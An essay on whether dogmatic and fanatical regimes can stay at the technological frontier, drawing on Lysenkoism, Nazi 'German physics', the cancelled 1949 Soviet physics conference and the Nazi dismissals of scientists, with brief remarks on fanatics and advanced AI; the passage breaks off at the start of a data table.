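# Whether dogmatic and fanatical regimes can stay at the technological frontier

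## The claim that fanaticism is a technological handicap

An old argument in the philosophy and sociology of science holds that dogmatic rulers damage their country's research, and that their states therefore lose technological races. Its supporters point to Nazi Germany, which drove many of its best physicists abroad after 1933, and to the Soviet Union, which suppressed genetics in favour of the theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. Its critics can point out that Nazi Germany also built the first long-range ballistic missile and that the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Artificial intelligence has made the dispute more important, because a government that cannot keep up with the best technology is less likely to control the most powerful AI systems.

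In steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Research advances by criticism. Scientists publish claims, other scientists look for faults in them, and the claims that fail drop out.
2. A state that enforces a doctrine punishes some of this criticism, namely whatever contradicts the doctrine or embarrasses the people who speak for it.
3. Errors that nobody may attack survive, so research in the affected fields slows or goes wrong.
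4. Scientists leave, because the state dismisses them as enemies or because they cannot work under its rules, and rival states gain their skills.
5. Officials learn to report what their superiors want to hear, and leaders choose projects and strategies on false information.
6. Rival states bear fewer of these costs, so the doctrinaire state falls behind.

A regime can suffer from slower research, emigration or bad information without suffering from the other two. The damage also depends on how far the ban on criticism reaches. A doctrine about class struggle or divine law has few consequences for metallurgy, so a ruler can enforce it strictly and still let metallurgists argue freely. Open societies also waste research money, follow scientific fashions and misinform their leaders, so a doctrinaire state falls behind only if its losses exceed theirs by more than it gains from directing money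 and people at a single goal.

### Merton, Polanyi and Popper

Most of the reasoning goes back to three writers of the mid-twentieth century. In a 1942 essay, the American sociologist Robert Merton wrote that scientists expect one another to judge claims without regard to who made them, share their results, put the work above private interest, and examine every belief sceptically, including beliefs that a church or state treats as sacred. He granted that science had grown up under many kinds of government and asked which kind allows it to develop furthest. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who left Berlin for Manchester in 1933, opposed British proposals to plan research centrally. In "The Republic of Science" (1962) he compared scientists to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle, each watching what the others have just fitted, and argued that under a single director the group would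 be only as effective as that director. The Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper defended the "open society", in which citizens can criticise their rulers and replace them without violence. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he argued that control of laboratories, journals, congresses and universities could bring scientific progress to a halt. Unlike the other two arguments, Polanyi's applies to any central planner, even one who holds no doctrine, so a Soviet failure that confirms it may be no evidence about dogma.

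### Fanatics, doctrines and dictators

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by David Althaus and Clare Harris, gives a recent version of the argument. It appeared on 12 February 2026 on two discussion sites, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. Althaus and Harris define ideological fanaticism as the combination of three traits: absolute certainty in a doctrine, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and willingness to use any means, including extreme violence. Each trait comes in degrees. A hypothetical "Bayesian Nazi", who adjusted his beliefs to the evidence, would lack absolute certainty and could still change his mind.

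In *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Fanaticism*, the philosopher Paul Katsafanas lists unwavering commitment, rigid certainty about that commitment, and willingness to impose hardship on oneself and others as features of fanaticism. He and Quassim Cassam hold that fanatics are also closed-minded, meaning that they refuse or are unable to engage seriously with relevant intellectual options. Heather Battaly doubts that fanatics need to be closed-minded. Her doubt matters for technology because a fanatic may be certain only about ends, such as the supremacy of one nation, while remaining open-minded about means and wanting the most accurate physics available. Closed-mindedness harms laboratory work only if it extends from the creed to technical questions.

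Several other terms need fixed meanings.

- Dogmatism is the refusal to let evidence revise a doctrine. It is one part of fanaticism and can occur without the rest.
- An ideological regime is a government that enforces an official doctrine, whether or not its leaders believe it fanatically.
- An authoritarian regime is a government without free elections or independent checks. It may be pragmatic and hold no strong doctrine.
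- The technological frontier is the best that anyone in the world can currently do in a given technology. Catching up means reproducing what others have already shown to be possible.
- A protected enclave is a field, institute or project that a regime exempts from doctrinal control because it wants the results.
- Information distortion is the falsification of reports by subordinates who fear those above them or wish to please them.

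Different parts of the argument apply to different kinds of regime. Under any dictator, whether or not the regime has a creed, subordinates who fear their superiors make false reports. A ban on a scientific theory requires an official doctrine, but it can continue after everyone has stopped believing that doctrine, because careerists will enforce it too. Fanatical leaders are also willing to accept losses for their convictions, for instance by dismissing an irreplaceable physicist because of his ancestry.

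Althaus and Harris describe China's present government as a pragmatic technocracy that has left Mao's fanaticism behind but still enforces ideological conformity. They guess that between 5% and 25% of the Communist Party's 100 million or more members are true believers. China's recent technological record is therefore evidence about the effects of official doctrine and authoritarian rule, but only weak evidence about the effects of fanaticism. The states they classify as clearly fanatical today are Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, which together have about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its economic output.

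### The penalty and the ways round it

Althaus and Harris argue that dogmatism slows science and technology and eventually weakens a state's ability to compete with more open societies. They call this the "epistemic penalty" of fanaticism and give four examples. Mao's Great Leap Forward, a campaign begun in 1958 to industrialise China rapidly, led to a famine that killed around 30 million people, which they attribute to delusional theories of agriculture. Germany's wartime uranium project failed, in their view, partly because the Nazis rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics", though historians dispute this. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor united a previously isolationist United States against it. The Islamic State spent resources on holding Dabiq, a Syrian town of no strategic value, because it was the prophesied site of a final battle.

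Only the German case concerns a research programme. In the other three, leaders made ruinous decisions. That is a real harm of dogmatism, but it is different from a technological handicap, since a well-equipped state can still be badly led.

They also argue that fanatical regimes lose scientists to emigration. The refugees from Nazism included the "Martians", a group of Hungarian-born scientists, several of whom later worked on the American atomic bomb. For the present day, they cite a figure that over 70% of Chinese students who earn doctorates in science and engineering in the United States stay there. They concede in a footnote that open societies may attract people largely because they offer better economic prospects, and they note that the most oppressive regimes close the border. They also argue that fanatical governments misallocate money, because they have to spend on repression and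 enforcing orthodoxy what a liberal government could spend on education or industry.

Althaus and Harris then make two large concessions, prompted by the German V-2 rocket and the Soviet nuclear arsenal. First, fanatical regimes can allow undogmatic thinking in the fields that bring them power. Althaus and Harris call this pragmatic compartmentalisation and credit it with helping the Soviet Union remain a superpower for decades despite severe economic inefficiency. Second, such regimes can steal from more open societies, and the authors worry that states with strong hacking capabilities will take the trained parameters of advanced AI models. Theft alone can help a regime catch up with the societies it steals from but not overtake them, a limit that doesn't apply to compartmentalisation if the regime leaves the protected fields alone for long enough.

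Elsewhere, the essay says that fanatical regimes can often maintain or even advance their technology while wisdom, moral reflection and public decision-making decay. Althaus repeats the point in a reply to a reader, saying that technical progress requires only a narrow form of rationality. This is in tension with the claim that dogmatism slows science. Both can be true only if a fanatical state still advances, but more slowly and at greater expense than its open rivals.

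Fanatical regimes may also want weapons more than other states do. According to a figure that Althaus and Harris cite, full democracies spend on average about 40% less on their armed forces than authoritarian regimes do. North Korea probably devotes around a quarter of its output to its military and nuclear programmes while many of its people are malnourished. A state that is inefficient at research can still develop advanced weapons if it outspends every other state relative to its means. Freedom from moral restraint has helped less. Althaus and Harris judge that the lethal human experiments of Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan gave those states no large advantage.

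### Why a lag would matter

Althaus and Harris are interested in this question because they worry about deliberate cruelty. As technology improves, they argue, the world's suffering will depend less on disease and hunger and more on the intentions of powerful people. Some fanatics regard the suffering of their enemies as good in itself. In an online survey of six countries, Althaus and Harris counted the respondents who agreed that people should create a hell if none exists, chose "forever" as the proper length of extreme punishment for the most evil people, and thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. These respondents made up 11–14% of the sample in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Answers to such abstract questions are notoriously unreliable, as they acknowledge. But advanced AI could let a government act on wishes of this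 kind at enormous scale, so it matters a great deal whether the governments most likely to hold them will have the technology.

Althaus and Harris conclude that if fanaticism is a lasting handicap, fanatical governments' prospects worsen the longer the world takes to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. But they caution that if fanatics developed AGI first, they could entrench their rule before the slow disadvantages took effect.

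A regime that lags technologically might also keep control of part of the world. North Korea deters far richer enemies with weapons that others invented decades earlier, and the authors think that a future divided among several powers, some of them fanatical, could last indefinitely. In a separate forum comment, Althaus guessed that the chance of a totalitarian or fanatical regime controlling a non-trivial share of the future and causing vast suffering there is "perhaps even more than 1%", though he admitted that he had not thought much about the number. Falling behind makes a regime less likely to dominate the world, but it does much less to stop the regime from surviving with a dangerous arsenal.

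### One project, a lasting lead, a whole economy

Much of the disagreement over the historical record comes from people answering different questions. Some ask whether an ideological regime can reach the frontier in a single project, others whether it can stay there while its rivals keep improving, and others whether it can stay there across its whole economy.

Dictatorships succeed most easily at single projects. The leader can set the goal, give the project priority for money and materials, and protect its staff from political harassment for a few years. The V-2 succeeded this way at the technological frontier. With its first atomic bomb, the Soviet Union was catching up. The bomb came four years after the American one, and its designers knew from the start that it could be built.

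Keeping a technological lead requires more than gaining one, because the regime has to train a second generation of specialists, abandon designs that its own heroes built, and notice early when a foreign rival has found a better approach. If specialists are exempt from doctrine only because one patron favours them, the exemption may not last that long. Leading across a whole economy presents a different difficulty, because useful improvements come from thousands of firms and laboratories that no minister is watching. A regime can exempt a protected enclave from doctrinal control, but it would give up that control if it exempted everyone.

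Which of these questions matters for AI depends on how AI develops. If the first state to build a sufficiently capable system gains a decisive advantage, a regime may need to reach the frontier only once. If the advantage goes to whoever can keep supplying chips, electricity and skilled people for decades, the condition of the wider economy matters much more.

### What else could explain the record

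Every historical case has other possible explanations for its outcome, most obviously wealth and population. Nazi Germany fought a coalition with far more people, oil and factories, and would probably have lost the war even if its physics profession had been undamaged. The Soviet Union was poorer than the United States throughout the Cold War. War also distorts research, because it brings in money for weapons but destroys the laboratories that develop them. Iran and North Korea work under sanctions that restrict their access to equipment, software and foreign colleagues, so their slow progress alone is not enough to determine how much doctrine holds them back.

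Different starting points also distort comparisons between regimes, though less obviously. Germany in 1933 had perhaps the strongest scientific establishment in the world, so the new government could waste a great deal of talent and still produce impressive machines. Russia in 1917 was far behind Western Europe in industry, so the later gap between Soviet and American technology partly reflects the gap that the Bolsheviks inherited. Comparing levels of technology therefore makes the Nazis look better and the Soviets look worse than they should, while comparing rates of change roughly reverses the bias. The same problem applies today. Althaus and Harris name the fanatics' weak starting position as perhaps the most important reason to expect them to lose, but that reason would hold even if dogma did no harm to research.

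Economic and political chaos can also lead to fanatical rule, because it makes fanatical movements more attractive, as it did in Germany before 1933. A country under fanatical rule may therefore have been heading for trouble anyway.

The two Koreas look like the cleanest test, because one people with one history split in the middle of the twentieth century and the South is now more than twenty times richer. Althaus and Harris treat the split almost as a natural experiment in the effects of ideological fanaticism. Others read it as a lesson about institutions, but Althaus and Harris reply that Kim Il Sung and his ideology created the North's institutions. They may well be right about that, but the comparison still doesn't separate the effects of dogma from those of central planning, isolation, sanctions and an enormous military budget, which all arrived together and any of which could hold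 back a country's engineers.

Comparisons within a single country avoid some of these difficulties. Soviet geneticists and physicists lived under the same government, in the same economy and through the same wars, yet the party's doctrine damaged genetics far more than physics.

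## How doctrine takes over a science, and when it fails to

Soviet genetics and Soviet physics came under attack within months of each other. In August 1948 a meeting in Moscow ended open work on genetics for years. The following winter, officials prepared a national conference on the philosophical errors of physicists and scheduled it for March 1949, but it never took place. A similar attack had already failed in Nazi Germany, where campaigners wanted a "German physics" cleansed of Einstein's theories. Scientists with grievances against more successful colleagues took a leading part in all three attacks. The attackers of genetics were the only group that had a practical benefit to promise the rulers and the only one that managed to shut down debate.

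### Soviet genetics

The Soviet government at first supported genetics, hoping for better crops. It was generous to the plant breeder Nikolai Vavilov, who collected seeds in about 50 countries. When the English geneticist William Bateson visited in 1925, Vavilov was running 400 research stations with around 20,000 workers, according to *Human genetics in troubled times and places*. In 1929 Vavilov became president of the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences (the Agricultural Academy), which was separate from the older and more prestigious Academy of Sciences.

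Trofim Lysenko, a young agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, worked at a breeding station in Azerbaijan that belonged to Vavilov's institute. In the late 1920s he began to promote vernalization, chilling the seed of winter cereals so that farmers can sow it in spring. The effect was real, but Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky (2019), in *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*, note that researchers in the United States, Russia and Germany had already studied it without finding any increase in yields. Lysenko claimed large increases. He also claimed that the treatment changed the plants' heredity, which geneticists knew to be false.

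He made these promises when officials wanted a fast remedy for the crisis that Stalin's forced collectivisation had caused in agriculture. In November 1929 several leading breeders and plant physiologists called vernalization promising but advised thorough testing first. In 1931 the government ordered the immediate use of vernalization. Geneticists said they needed four or five years to produce a new crop variety, but Lysenko said he could do it in two or three. After the famine of 1932–1933, which killed about six million people, the agriculture minister told Vavilov to give Lysenko every assistance, and Vavilov did so in good faith.

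The philosophy came after the farming technique. In 1932 Isai Prezent, who led a society of Marxist biologists, joined Lysenko, and together they built a theory that denied the existence of genes and held that breeders could "retrain" plants by changing their surroundings. They called it Michurinism after Ivan Michurin, a popular fruit breeder who died in 1935 and whose main ideas had nothing in common with theirs. By 1935 vernalization had proved laborious, and it sometimes did harm by reducing the share of seeds that sprouted. Lysenko blamed the failures on enemies, an explanation that suited Stalin as he prepared his purges.

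Lysenko took control of the institutions with the help of the secret police. Vavilov lost the presidency of the Agricultural Academy in 1935. The police shot his successor, Aleksandr Muralov, and two of Muralov's deputies soon after an April 1937 meeting at which Lysenko complained that the academy's leaders gave him poor support. The state executed 12 of the academy's 52 full members between 1936 and 1938, and Lysenko became president in 1938. The next year he and Prezent complained to the prime minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that Vavilov was making anti-Soviet statements. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in early 1943. Lysenko took over Vavilov's Institute of Genetics.

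Even this did not end the argument. Schools and universities continued to teach genetics, and biologists to criticise Lysenko in print, until 1948. After the war they sent the party leadership many letters about his intolerance and methods. In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, the head of the science section in the party's propaganda department, publicly joined the critics.

In 1948 Lysenko went over Zhdanov's head and complained about him to Stalin. He had already written to Stalin in October 1947 to report on a branching wheat he was growing from seed Stalin had given him. In that letter he also asked for administrative measures against the geneticists, whose theory he linked to racism and eugenics. Stalin answered within days that Michurin's theory was the only scientific one. Historians disagree about how close Lysenko came to defeat. Alexei Kojevnikov (1996), in *President of Stalin's Academy*,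 argues that he had almost lost the first round and saved himself with a clever appeal to Stalin. Borinskaya and colleagues think he was bound to win, because the Cold War had made foreign science suspect and Stalin needed someone to blame for another famine, which had killed about two million people after the war. Stalin's reply of October 1947 favours their view. But the party's science supervisor evidently did not know which side Stalin had taken, so the contest was still open for everyone below Stalin.

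The Agricultural Academy met from 31 July to 7 August 1948. Lysenko and his allies had prepared the session in secret, and the government had just appointed 35 new full members without an election. Stalin edited Lysenko's main speech himself and removed much of its talk of "bourgeois" science, because he rejected the idea that every science belongs to a class. About 700 people attended, most of Lysenko's critics stayed away, and only 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics. On the last day Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had examined and approved his report.

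That sentence closed the debate because, Kojevnikov explains, Soviet scientific meetings borrowed their rules from the Communist Party. Party members could dispute an unsettled question until a congress voted on it. After the vote, the losing side had to dissolve, and nobody could raise the matter again. Three of the eight defenders recanted at once and four did so later. The geneticist Iosif Rapoport refused, and the party expelled him.

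On 23 August the minister of higher education, Sergei Kaftanov, ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively fought Michurinism. Officials withdrew and destroyed textbooks, and laboratories lost stocks of mutant strains that had taken years to breed. Several biologists killed themselves. The physicist Sergei Vavilov, Nikolai's younger brother and president of the Academy of Sciences, publicly endorsed Lysenko's ideas, though he wrote in his diary that everything was "so sad and shameful". In return for his endorsement, the authorities let him carry out the purge of his own academy, which lost fewer people than the universities did.

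More than 3,000 biologists lost their jobs or their freedom in the campaign against genetics, according to the usual estimate, which is rough. Vladimir Strunnikov, who headed an official commission on the history of Soviet genetics, recorded the dismissal of 127 teachers, 66 of them professors, in the autumn of 1948. His total of "several thousand" includes people who were only demoted or moved out of senior posts. By a narrower estimate, about 300 geneticists suffered administrative persecution after the session. Nobody knows exactly how many geneticists and agronomists died in the purges of the 1930s. Some of them would probably have died even without Lysenko, since the police also shot many engineers, officers and party officials.

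#### Export and end

Almost all socialist countries taught Michurinist biology, partly to show loyalty to Moscow, but its influence varied with local circumstances. It had little effect on research in East Germany, and Hungarian biologists began to criticise it as early as 1953. In China it dominated biology from 1949, and the authorities forbade open discussion of standard genetics until 1956, when they allowed its supporters to speak freely at a symposium. The geneticist Tan Jiazhen said there that the Chinese had dared to criticise Lysenko once the Soviet Union began to do so. Chinese geneticists soon suffered persecution again, this time along with scientists in every other field.

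In the Soviet Union, Lysenko's position weakened even before Stalin died. Prezent lost his posts and his party membership in 1951, and in 1952 Stalin let a botanical journal print an attack on Lysenko's theory of species. But Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted Lysenko's new promises about yields. In 1955 more than 300 scientists signed a letter asking the party to end Lysenko's domination of biology. Lysenko lost the presidency of the Agricultural Academy but stayed on as Khrushchev's adviser. Geneticists recovered their freedom to teach and do research only after the party removed Khrushchev in October 1964. In 1965 a joint commission of the two academies concluded that Lysenko's work was unreliable. His supporters still held many posts, and the official who had chaired the 1948 session ran the Agricultural Academy from 1965 to 1978.

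#### The damage

The harm to biology is well documented. While researchers abroad worked out the structure of DNA and founded molecular biology, Soviet biologists had to work by standards that Borinskaya and colleagues describe as at best half a century old. No genetics textbook appeared between 1948 and 1963, so students missed the subject for half a generation. The 1948 session also encouraged imitators in neighbouring fields. Olga Lepeshinskaia claimed to have watched cells form from unstructured living matter, and official meetings praised her for it. Useful ideas were lost too. The geneticist Aleksandr Serebrovsky had worked out in principle how to control insect pests by releasing insects with rearranged chromosomes. *Lysenko and the Screwworm Fly* recounts that his proposal was ignored in the turmoil of the 1930s, decades before the method became known elsewhere.

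Estimates of the harm to harvests are much weaker. Lysenko promised Stalin 15,000 kilograms of wheat per hectare when ordinary fields yielded 700 to 800 and fields in the best conditions about 2,000. The gap between his promise and the result is evidence of his dishonesty, but it doesn't show how much grain the country lost. To calculate that, historians would need to know what the same farms would have produced with sound agronomy, and collectivisation, grain seizures, drought and war had also reduced their output. The famine of 1932–1933 helped Lysenko gain power, and he cannot be blamed for it because he did not yet control agricultural science. According to some Chinese accounts, his methods contributed to the famine after 1958, but that famine also had larger causes.

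Quiet disobedience limited the harm. Pavel Luk'ianenko, a former student of Vavilov, used genetic methods to breed a high-yielding, rust-resistant wheat and told the 1948 session that he owed it to Michurinist biology. Practical breeders could keep using methods that worked if they praised the doctrine. Laboratory geneticists could not protect themselves this way, because the doctrine denied that the genes they studied existed.

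### "German physics"

Two Nobel laureates, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, led the movement that called itself *Deutsche Physik*. Lenard had won the 1905 prize for experiments on cathode rays (streams of electrons), and Stark the 1919 prize for showing that an electric field splits the lines in the spectrum of light from atoms. Philip Ball (2014), in *How 2 Pro-Nazi Nobelists Attacked Einstein's "Jewish Science"*, describes them as able experimenters whom the new mathematical physics had left behind. Each believed that Einstein had stolen an idea from him. In the 1920s Lenard began to explain relativity's success in racial terms, claiming that Jews spun abstract theory while "Aryans" observed nature.

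Lenard and Stark publicly supported Hitler in 1924, nine years before he took power, and they wanted to run German physics in return. But they had little to offer beyond loyalty and flattering ideas about race. Lysenko could at least promise the Soviet government wheat, while Lenard and Stark could not promise the German government anything it needed from a physics with less mathematics.

After 1933, Stark headed the national institute for physical measurement and, for about two years, the main agency for research grants. But he kept losing influence through quarrels with other Nazis, according to *Compromising with Hitler* (2024), a chapter in the historian Mark Walker's book on the German bomb project. He also lacked the united support of experimental physicists. The biographical essay *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* names one of them, Max Wien, among those who backed the theorists.

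The decisive fight was over a professorship in Munich. Arnold Sommerfeld, who had taught many of Germany's best theorists, retired in 1935 and wanted Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, to succeed him. Heisenberg was a conservative and not Jewish, so his opponents attacked him for his ideas. In July 1937 the SS newspaper *Das Schwarze Korps* called him a "white Jew", meaning a non-Jew who thought like a Jew. It also compared him to Carl von Ossietzky, a pacifist journalist whom the Nazis had put in a concentration camp.

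Heisenberg wrote to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, to ask whether the government shared Stark's opinion of him and to say that he would resign if it did. His mother, who knew Himmler's mother, passed the letter on. *The Failure of Aryan Physics* (Moment, 2024), Robert Siegel's review of Walker's book, suggests that Heisenberg must have known how bad his resignation would look abroad. The SS investigated him for about a year. Ludwig Prandtl, the country's leading expert on aerodynamics, wrote to Himmler on his behalf in July 1938, and Himmler cleared Heisenberg. A course chronology, *The rise of Nazism to the beginning of the war*, quotes Himmler as saying that he thought Heisenberg decent and that losing or killing a fairly young man who could train the next generation would do Germany too much harm.

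Himmler protected Heisenberg but did not give him the Munich chair, which went to Wilhelm Müller, a supporter of Deutsche Physik, in December 1939. Müller was not a theoretical physicist and, according to *Bruno Touschek* (2011), had never published in a physics journal. Munich thus lost one of the world's best schools of theoretical physics. Müller chose Ludwig Glaser, a student of Stark's, as his assistant. Glaser was such a violent racist that he became an embarrassment, and the authorities moved him to Poland and then to Prague.

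The movement won a chair but could not impose its doctrine on the profession. Established physicists argued that one could use Einstein's physics and reject the man, and that someone else would have discovered relativity if he had not. In November 1940 the two camps debated in Munich, and those who stayed to the end signed a statement that accepted theoretical physics as indispensable and special relativity as well confirmed. Officials largely ignored Deutsche Physik after that. In defending relativity, the physicists wrote Einstein out of its history, which Walker calls arguably Heisenberg's greatest compromise with Nazism. The movement did much less direct damage to research than the racial laws, which had already driven Jewish physicists from their posts.

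### The physics conference that never met

Soviet critics of physics took their vocabulary from Lenin, who in a book of 1908–1909 had accused some physicists of "idealism", the belief that things do not exist independently of the mind. Relativity and quantum mechanics were easy to accuse of idealism. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr taught that an electron appears as a wave or as a particle depending on the experiment, and to a strict materialist this seemed to make nature depend on the observer. Early in 1948 Moisei Markov, a physicist at the Academy of Sciences, published a materialist defence of Bohr. The philosopher Aleksandr Maksimov replied that Bohr's philosophy was garbage.

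Behind the philosophical dispute was a quarrel between the Academy of Sciences and Moscow University. The academy had the best institutes, the journals and most of the prestige. The university's physicists complained that the academicians monopolised these, and the academicians accused the university of sheltering bad science. In 1944 the university had refused to give Igor Tamm, a distinguished theorist from the academy, the chair he had founded there before the war. Ichikawa (2013), in *Soviet Physicists during the War*, traces much of the bitterness to wartime evacuation. The government had sent universities and academy institutes to different places, and academy scientists built up a record of successful military research that many of their university colleagues envied. When Lysenko triumphed in August 1948, the university physicists saw how they might defeat the academicians.

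That November the ministry of higher education drafted a letter asking the party for permission to hold a conference against idealism in physics. Before signing it with the minister, Kaftanov, Sergei Vavilov added a clause giving the academy's physicists a place at the meeting. Kojevnikov thinks Vavilov had learned from genetics, where Lysenko had fixed the result inside the Agricultural Academy before the Academy of Sciences could react. The party secretariat approved the plan on 31 January 1949 and set the conference for 21–26 March.

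The organising committee met 41 times in about three months. University physicists attended at least twice as often as their opponents and spoke at least three times as often. From late January the accusers could also draw on a national press campaign against "cosmopolitans", most of them Jews. They searched old books for idealist phrases and attacked the theorist Yakov Frenkel for things he had said in 1931. By mid-March the committee had invited 600 participants, approved almost all the speeches and drafted a resolution. The draft condemned Lev Landau and Abram Joffe for servility to the West, Pyotr Kapitza for cosmopolitanism, and Frenkel and Markov for spreading idealism. It also called for new editorial boards, a national physical society and more money and graduate students for the universities, but it did not propose to ban any theory.

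The conference did not open on 21 March as scheduled. On 9 April the secretariat postponed it indefinitely, and officials never revived it.

#### Two readings of the cancellation

Physicists have long told the story that Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet bomb project, warned his political chief, Lavrenty Beria, that the conference would harm work on the bomb, and that Beria or Stalin then stopped it. The historian David Holloway accepts this account in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* (Vizgin, 1999) places it in a longer history. Nuclear physics and particle accelerators depend on quantum mechanics and relativity, so physicists could tell officials that attacking those theories would endanger the bomb project. Vizgin argues that this defence saved physics from the fate of genetics. Borinskaya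 and colleagues likewise say that only the military importance of nuclear research prevented the conference.

Kojevnikov found no document to support the Kurchatov story and gives reasons to doubt it. Nobody could safely argue, even in private, that correct philosophy might harm correct physics. Kurchatov had not yet tested a bomb and was not yet secure or influential. The party secretariat made the final decision, and Kojevnikov found no sign that Beria or Stalin was involved.

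Kojevnikov suggests a bureaucratic manoeuvre instead. On 2 April Kaftanov proposed 10 May as the new date, and for the first time Vavilov's signature was missing from the request. Dmitry Shepilov, the head of the propaganda department, forwarded it with a note that preparations were inadequate and the conference should be postponed, but he gave no date. Vavilov was apparently in the room when the secretariat took up the item, because he had to report on something else. The secretaries had many decisions to make that day and seem to have approved Shepilov's wording without much thought. Kojevnikov credits the outcome to the physicists' "skill—or luck" in the political games of Stalinism.

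His objections weaken the popular story but do not refute it, because a spoken warning to Beria might have left no written record. His own version also relies on inference about Vavilov's part in the affair, which is the crucial point. The documents he cites for the manoeuvre begin on 2 April, twelve days after the conference should have opened, so they do not explain why it did not open in March. Other historians have proposed that the reason was a concern for secrecy, or a bargain in which Vavilov gave the committee's chairman, Aleksandr Topchiev, a high academy post. Pechenkin (2025), in *Ideological pressure on science in the Soviet Union*, still finds no documented answer.

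A weaker version of the nuclear shield has better support. Kojevnikov himself reports that the accusers left people in the bomb project alone. The protection was incomplete, though, since the draft resolution named Landau even while his group was doing calculations for the bomb. The two sides also disagree about how much was at stake. If Kojevnikov is right about the resolution, the conference would have humiliated several great physicists and moved jobs and money to their rivals, but left quantum mechanics in the curriculum. That would have been serious harm, but less than genetics suffered. However, some committee members wanted the meeting to be as severe as the August session, and a public condemnation could have led to worse than the resolution called for.

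Doctrine did some harm to physics too. Pechenkin describes careerists who rose by displaying orthodoxy, textbooks with obligatory philosophical prefaces, and a general conformism that narrowed research. But he finds that the disputes over quantum physics and quantum chemistry led to no imprisonments or large staff changes, and Soviet work in both fields continued to enter the international literature.

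### Why genetics fell and physics survived

The most popular explanation, that rulers spare whatever their armies need, fits Soviet physics at least in part but fits the German case poorly. Himmler cleared Heisenberg in July 1938, five months before chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, so he cannot have been thinking of an atomic bomb, though he may have given weight to Prandtl's opinion because the air force depended on Prandtl's field. The explanation also fails for Soviet linguistics. In June 1950 Stalin intervened against the followers of Nikolai Marr's anti-Western theory of language, who seemed likely to become the Lysenkos of their subject, and restored conventional comparative linguistics, which had no military value. The state needed food as badly as weapons, but that need made officials in the 1930s impatient with Vavilov's honest timetable and receptive to Lysenko, who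 promised results in half the time.

Another explanation is that errors come to light sooner in some fields than in others. A failed bomb test is obvious the same day, but a bad theory of wheat can survive for years because poor harvests can be blamed on the weather. Lysenko used this delay, replacing each failed promise with a new one before anyone had assessed the last. But agronomists already knew by 1935 that vernalization did not work as he claimed, and the government let him explain away the evidence as sabotage. The physicists had no successful test to point to in March 1949 either, since the first Soviet bomb did not explode until that August. If the prospect of a test protected them, it was because the leaders knew they would soon see a result that no one could explain away.

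Stalin's personal interest explains more. He believed that living things inherit characteristics their parents acquired during life, he had given Lysenko the seed for the branching wheat, and he edited the speech that ended the debate. Khrushchev's faith in Lysenko then kept genetics out of favour for another decade, even as the regime became less repressive. The critics of physics had no comparable patron. Hitler had visited Lenard at home in 1926, but he did not make relativity a matter of state, and the question fell to Himmler, who had no stake in Stark's career. A leader's interest ends the argument, but the winner depends on what the leader happens to believe, and it is not always the dogmatic side. In linguistics Stalin sided against the dogma, and he wrote in his essay on the subject that no science can develop without a conflict of opinions, although he had closed the debate in genetics.

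Rivalry between institutions explains where the attacks came from, but it appears in all three cases, so it cannot by itself explain why one attack succeeded and two failed. Kojevnikov counts five large "discussions" in the last years of Stalin's life that drew Stalin's attention, and hundreds of small ones that drew little or no attention from any politician. In most of them, scholars translated old quarrels over jobs and concepts into the party's language, and the effects ranged from extremely damaging to irrelevant. Scientists were using the vocabulary and rules the party supplied against one another, which doesn't fit the simple picture of officials imposing doctrine from above.

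But the rivals had different means of winning. Lysenko presided over an academy that could issue a binding verdict, and he had a complete replacement for genetics, with its own textbooks, heroes and farming methods. The Moscow University physicists had to share their committee with the academy they were attacking, and they had no alternative physics to teach. Stark could block an appointment, but he had no body that could bind the whole profession. Scientific strength did not protect Soviet genetics, which had won recognition abroad in the 1920s.

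Three cases are too few to rank these explanations with confidence, particularly when the reason for the 1949 cancellation is unknown. But they suggest that the outcome depended at least as much on people and procedures as on the content of the doctrine, since Marxist philosophers found as much to condemn in Bohr's physics as in genetics.

The physicists were spared in 1949, and their later standing helped the biologists. Landau, Tamm and leading figures in the nuclear and space programmes signed the 1955 letter against Lysenko, and the party could not easily dismiss them as enemies of Soviet science. In 1956 and 1957, while Lysenko still advised Khrushchev on agriculture, geneticists set up new laboratories inside the Academy of Sciences' physics institutes.

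## Dismissal and flight of scientists

On 7 April 1933, just over two months after Hitler took power, his government passed the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service. Most German professors were civil servants, and further ordinances extended the law to university staff who were not. The law forced officials of "non-Aryan" descent to retire, and one Jewish grandparent was enough to qualify as "non-Aryan". It also let the government dismiss anyone whose past politics made their loyalty doubtful, including every member of the Communist Party. Jewish officials could stay if they had held their posts since August 1914, had fought at the front, or had lost a father or son in the First World War. The citizenship laws of 1935 ended that exemption, but by then many of the scientists it covered had resigned, among them the Nobel laureates James Franck and Fritz Haber.

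Unlike the campaign for "German physics", the law took no account of what a scientist thought about relativity. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger 2010) cites a contemporary count of 1,111 dismissals in 1933 and 1934, about 15% of all university researchers. In mathematics, Waldinger finds that 41 of 224 professors (18.3%) lost their posts by the end of 1934, counting everyone with the right to lecture as a professor. Jews made up about 0.7% of the German population. Fifteen of the 33 mathematics departments lost nobody, while Berlin lost 5 of its 13 professors and Göttingen 10 of 17. David Hilbert told the education minister in 1934 that there was really no mathematics left in Göttingen, after the minister asked how it was doing without its Jews.

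The scientists who had to leave were on average more productive than those who stayed, so headcounts understate the damage. The figures below come from Waldinger's 2012 draft of *Bombs, Brains, and Science* and include Austrian universities, where the dismissals began after Germany annexed the country in 1938.

| Subject | Share of scientists dismissed, 1933–1940 | Their share of top-journal papers before 1933 | Their share of citations to those papers |
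|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 15.0% | 23.8% | 64.0% |
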